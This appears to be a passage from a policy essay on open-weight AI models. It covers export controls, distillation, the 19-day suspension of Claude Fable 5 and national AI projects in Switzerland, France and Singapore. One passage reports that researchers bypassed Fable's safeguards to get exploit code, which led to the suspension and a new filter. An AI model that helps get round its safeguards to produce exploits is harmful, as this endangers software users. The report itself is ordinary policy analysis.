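The dispute affects influence because closed laboratories' spending may be contributing to their competitors' progress. If distillation explains much of the Chinese models' quality, blocking it would lengthen the American lead of about four months. If it explains little, a crackdown would mainly burden smaller American developers who use the same technique. Closed laboratories can watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off, which they could not do if they published their weights. The Manhattan Institute cites fear of distillation as one reason the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

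Those laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Without this condition, the exemption would let the largest sellers of closed models work together and give their smaller competitors nothing in return.

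### Two readings of what governments fear

On one reading, open models move influence from American incumbents to Chinese ones. American advocates of a harder line believe that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent. The Chinese draft supports their view, since it would let Beijing delay or refuse a release that foreign users were waiting for. But customers can easily switch between open models, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection offer American ones. American companies also collect much of the money. When Airbnb runs Qwen through an American provider, the provider earns the fee, and Alibaba may earn nothing.

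The Chinese companies that have gained include the newcomers Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as Alibaba, which was one of China's largest companies long before the AI boom. The draft would suit Alibaba better than smaller laboratories, because Alibaba has its own data centres abroad, while they depend more on foreign companies to run their models.

On the other reading, openness weakens both governments, because their strongest powers apply to developers and end once a model is published. Washington could make Anthropic switch off Fable but cannot switch off K3, and Beijing cannot enforce its content rules on a retrained copy of R1. Both governments still have power over domestic organisations that use the models. Congress can question Airbnb about its use of Qwen, for example, but officials cannot easily find out what a student runs on a laptop. The loss of control is therefore greatest for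 small models and individual users, and much smaller for large companies running frontier models in data centres.

Governments' loss of control over released models explains more of Beijing's conduct than rivalry with the United States does. Beijing would have little reason to demand notice before companies send weights abroad if open models simply shifted influence from the United States to China. Rivalry better explains why Washington promotes American open models and discourages Chinese ones, since copies of either are equally hard to recall. Both explanations can be right, because neither government can control existing copies, but each can still pressure the companies that future releases depend on.

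The two governments' policies also work against each other. Beijing's draft leaves Chinese companies free to serve foreigners through apps and paid interfaces, which keeps the weights under Chinese control. Washington's November rule on remote access pushes the same companies towards publishing their weights, which neither government can reverse.

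## What open models give smaller states

Most states have neither a leading AI laboratory nor control over the best chips, so decisions in Washington and Beijing affect what they can buy or download. Open models might free these states from foreign suppliers, or they might only replace an American supplier with a Chinese one.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off for everyone because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. The order covered even foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Older models stayed available. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to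 a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software faults and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of about 19 days. Anthropic had added a filter that recognises the reported technique and sends requests that use it to an older model. Mythos took longer to return. On 4 July The Tech Portal reported that only vetted American organisations could use it, although Anthropic had given Indian companies early access days before the order, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*.

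The suspension also hurt Americans, reportedly including the National Security Agency, and this harm may have helped end it quickly. A later order could cut off only foreigners if companies checked users' nationality, and foreign governments would then have fewer American allies in getting access back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. OpenAI has also restricted access at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

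What sellers did after the order is better documented than what customers did. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call all three releases responses to the order. But training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of the first two.

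GLM-5.2 may have contributed as much as the order to the jump in Chinese models' use on OpenRouter that June. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Few ministries could change suppliers in 19 days, so a lasting shift would appear in the contracts they sign over the following year.

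### What a supplier can do after a download

The order came from Anthropic's government, and Anthropic disagreed with it. A state that relies on a closed model therefore depends on both the developer and the country whose laws bind the developer. The table compares their powers over a closed model with the powers they keep after a state has downloaded a model's weights.

| Power | Closed model | Downloaded model on the state's own servers | Downloaded model on a foreign cloud |
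|---|---|---|---|
| End access | Developer or its government | Nobody abroad | Cloud company or its government |
| Raise the price | Developer | Nobody, unless the licence sets fees | Cloud company, within limits set by rival hosts |
| See what users ask | Developer | Only the state | Possibly the cloud company |
| Change how the model behaves | Developer | The state | The state, if it controls the copy |
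| Decide on the next version | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A foreign ministry's questions to an AI model may reveal its plans to a developer that monitors use. The ministry can hide its questions from the developer by running an open model on its own hardware, as Just Security (2024) points out, though criminals can get the same protection.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares the choice to renting or owning. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open models and would gain if governments took his advice to invest in them. His main figure is that three providers handle about 88% of companies' paid use of language models through APIs. It comes from an investment firm's estimate for the United States, so it is weak evidence about ministries elsewhere. The comparison is accurate for the first two columns of the table, but it leaves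 out the third, in which a state owns the model and rents the machine, and the last row, where ownership changes nothing.

A downloaded model can help a state even if it never becomes the state's main system, because it limits what the supplier of a closed model can charge. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 million a year to a tax authority, while an open model is worth $8 million and costs $1 million to run. The authority could gain $7 million a year from the open model, so the closed model's supplier can charge at most $3 million. Above that price, the authority would do better to switch. With no substitute, the supplier could charge up to $10 million.

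This bargaining power weakens as the copy becomes outdated. If the closed model improves until it is worth $15 million while the copy stays the same, the highest price the authority would pay rises to $8 million. The threat to leave also has to be believable. An authority with no servers or staff to run the open model would need months to switch, and its supplier would know that.

### Switzerland, France and Singapore

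The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counted 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Fifty of them develop language models. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the count, analyses it in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 train a model from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model and four do both. Switzerland, France and Singapore have each taken a different route.

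| | Apertus 70B | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and year | Switzerland, 2025 | France, 2025 | Singapore, 2025 |
| Who paid | Public research institutions | Private investors and customers | The government |
| Starting point | From scratch | From scratch | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 675 billion | 32 billion |
| Fewest 80-gigabyte chips for the weights, at 4 bits each | 1 | 5 | 1 (a good laptop is enough) |
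| Published | Weights, code and training data | Weights | Weights |

Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an open language model. Training its largest version took about six million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own training, that computing time would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, offers the model to businesses.

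A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens of training text. For Apertus, with 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Switzerland therefore used almost twice as much computation to train Apertus, which is clearly weaker at mathematics and programming, so a lack of hardware does not explain the gap. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and more experience. The Swiss team also left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, and devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English. Those choices benefit copyright holders and Romansh speakers but probably did not improve test scores.

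Mistral has far more money than the Swiss project. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and in September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion from investors led by ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. It has an agreement to supply the French armed forces. The French state gets a capable supplier that is subject to French law, without paying for all the research, but Mistral already keeps some models closed and could close the rest.

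For other governments, Mistral is another foreign supplier, though many Europeans may trust it more than an American or Chinese one. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have all used its models in national projects. But Consensus Drift finds no new national project that started from a Mistral model between February and the end of 2025, even as European politicians talked more about independence. New European projects increasingly trained their own models. The count does not cover governments that buy Mistral's services, so the company's influence may have grown in other ways. Morocco, for example, has since agreed to develop models with Mistral in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

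Singapore set aside S$70 million (about US$52 million) in 2023 for a two-year national language-model programme. Its SEA-LION project trained its first small models from scratch, then adapted Meta's Llama, later Google's Gemma and most recently Qwen. AI Singapore, the public body in charge, reported that on its own test of Southeast Asian languages, the Qwen version beat every other open model with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Indonesian companies built their Sahabat-AI models partly on SEA-LION's adaptation of a Californian model.

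The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. Singapore has changed suppliers repeatedly, and each time it could keep its own language data and tests, which are the expensive part to collect. It has to adapt each new model, but no supplier can take away the old one. Singapore therefore depends on its suppliers much less than Fable's customers did, though it still needs somebody to publish a better model.

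States can also take different parts of the technology from rival powers. The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a model built on Qwen, in September 2025, months after announcing Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American companies.

It is much less clear how much civil servants use any of these models than how the models were made. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to study how people use open models in practice before making rules. A national model that a ministry launches and then ignores gives the state experience, but no protection if a foreign company withdraws the system the ministry's staff use.

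### Chips, clouds, skills and the next release

All three countries need foreign chips. Switzerland trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and Mistral's data centres use them too. Chips that a state has already bought keep working, so the United States can limit the growth of a national project more easily than it can end one. Friendly governments cannot count on exemptions. An American rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to Switzerland and Singapore but not to France, though the United States withdrew the rule before it took effect.

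A state without enough chips can rent them, and a state without engineers can hire a company to run the model. The analyst firm theCUBE Research notes that this partly restores the dependence that open weights had removed. An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power over a network it had come to depend on. Weights are much easier to move than a telephone network, because engineers can copy them to another host in a day. The comparison fits better for the software, data connections and maintenance contracts around a model, which are harder to replace.

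A shortage of skilled staff also limits a state's independence. Singapore could switch from Gemma to Qwen because it employed people who knew how to adapt a model and test the result. A country without such staff would depend on a contractor to judge whether a new model was better.

A state's dependence on developers for future releases is the hardest to remove. Consensus Drift counts 36 uses of an existing model that national projects had disclosed by the end of 2025, with some projects using several. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 and Qwen for five. Both developers have since kept some of their best models closed, so more than half of the 36 uses involve model families whose future releases are uncertain. The Manhattan Institute similarly complains that American developers' open releases are voluntary and follow no schedule that users can plan around.

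Beijing's draft controls of October 2026 could restrict the supply further. Vivek Chilukuri, who also co-wrote the CNAS count, sees in the draft a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models (*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS). The Chinese share of national projects was still small but growing. Qwen was used in one new project in each quarter of 2025, and three of these were in Thailand and the UAE, both partners of the United States. *Consensus Drift* estimates that, at that pace, Chinese models could be the basis for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, unless developers stop publishing them.

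Smaller states could also supply each other with models. Of the 50 language-model projects, 43 have published weights or promised to. A country that lost access to new versions of Llama could start from Apertus, whose training data and code would also help it build a successor. But it would start from a weaker model and still need a large cluster. Sharing the cost among several governments, as the European Union's OpenEuroLLM project does, helps more with the need for a cluster than with the weaker starting model.

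### Independence abroad and power at home

AI suppliers can restrain the governments that use their models. Financial Express reports that early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the administration responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. A government that runs its own model doesn't need a supplier's permission. This may protect its citizens from a foreign company's decisions, but it may also remove one of the few outsiders able to refuse their government's requests.

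A case from Israel comes close to this. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Officers would be able to ask it about people under surveillance. That September Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services, after the same outlets reported that it stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had no such power over a model the unit ran itself.

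Most of the people under surveillance were not Israeli citizens, and the unit's power came mainly from its recordings. But a government that already collects such material can use a downloadable model to process it without relying on a supplier that might object.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, expects Chinese models to spread the Communist Party's information controls abroad. A government that adopts such a model can train those controls out, or it can keep the ones it finds convenient and add its own.

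Publishing a national model lets journalists and researchers test it for such limits. They cannot test Oman's Moein, which the government uses internally. But a Swiss citizen cannot learn from Apertus's public files whether the police use the model to read his messages. He would need the police's own records, or a court that can order the police to answer.
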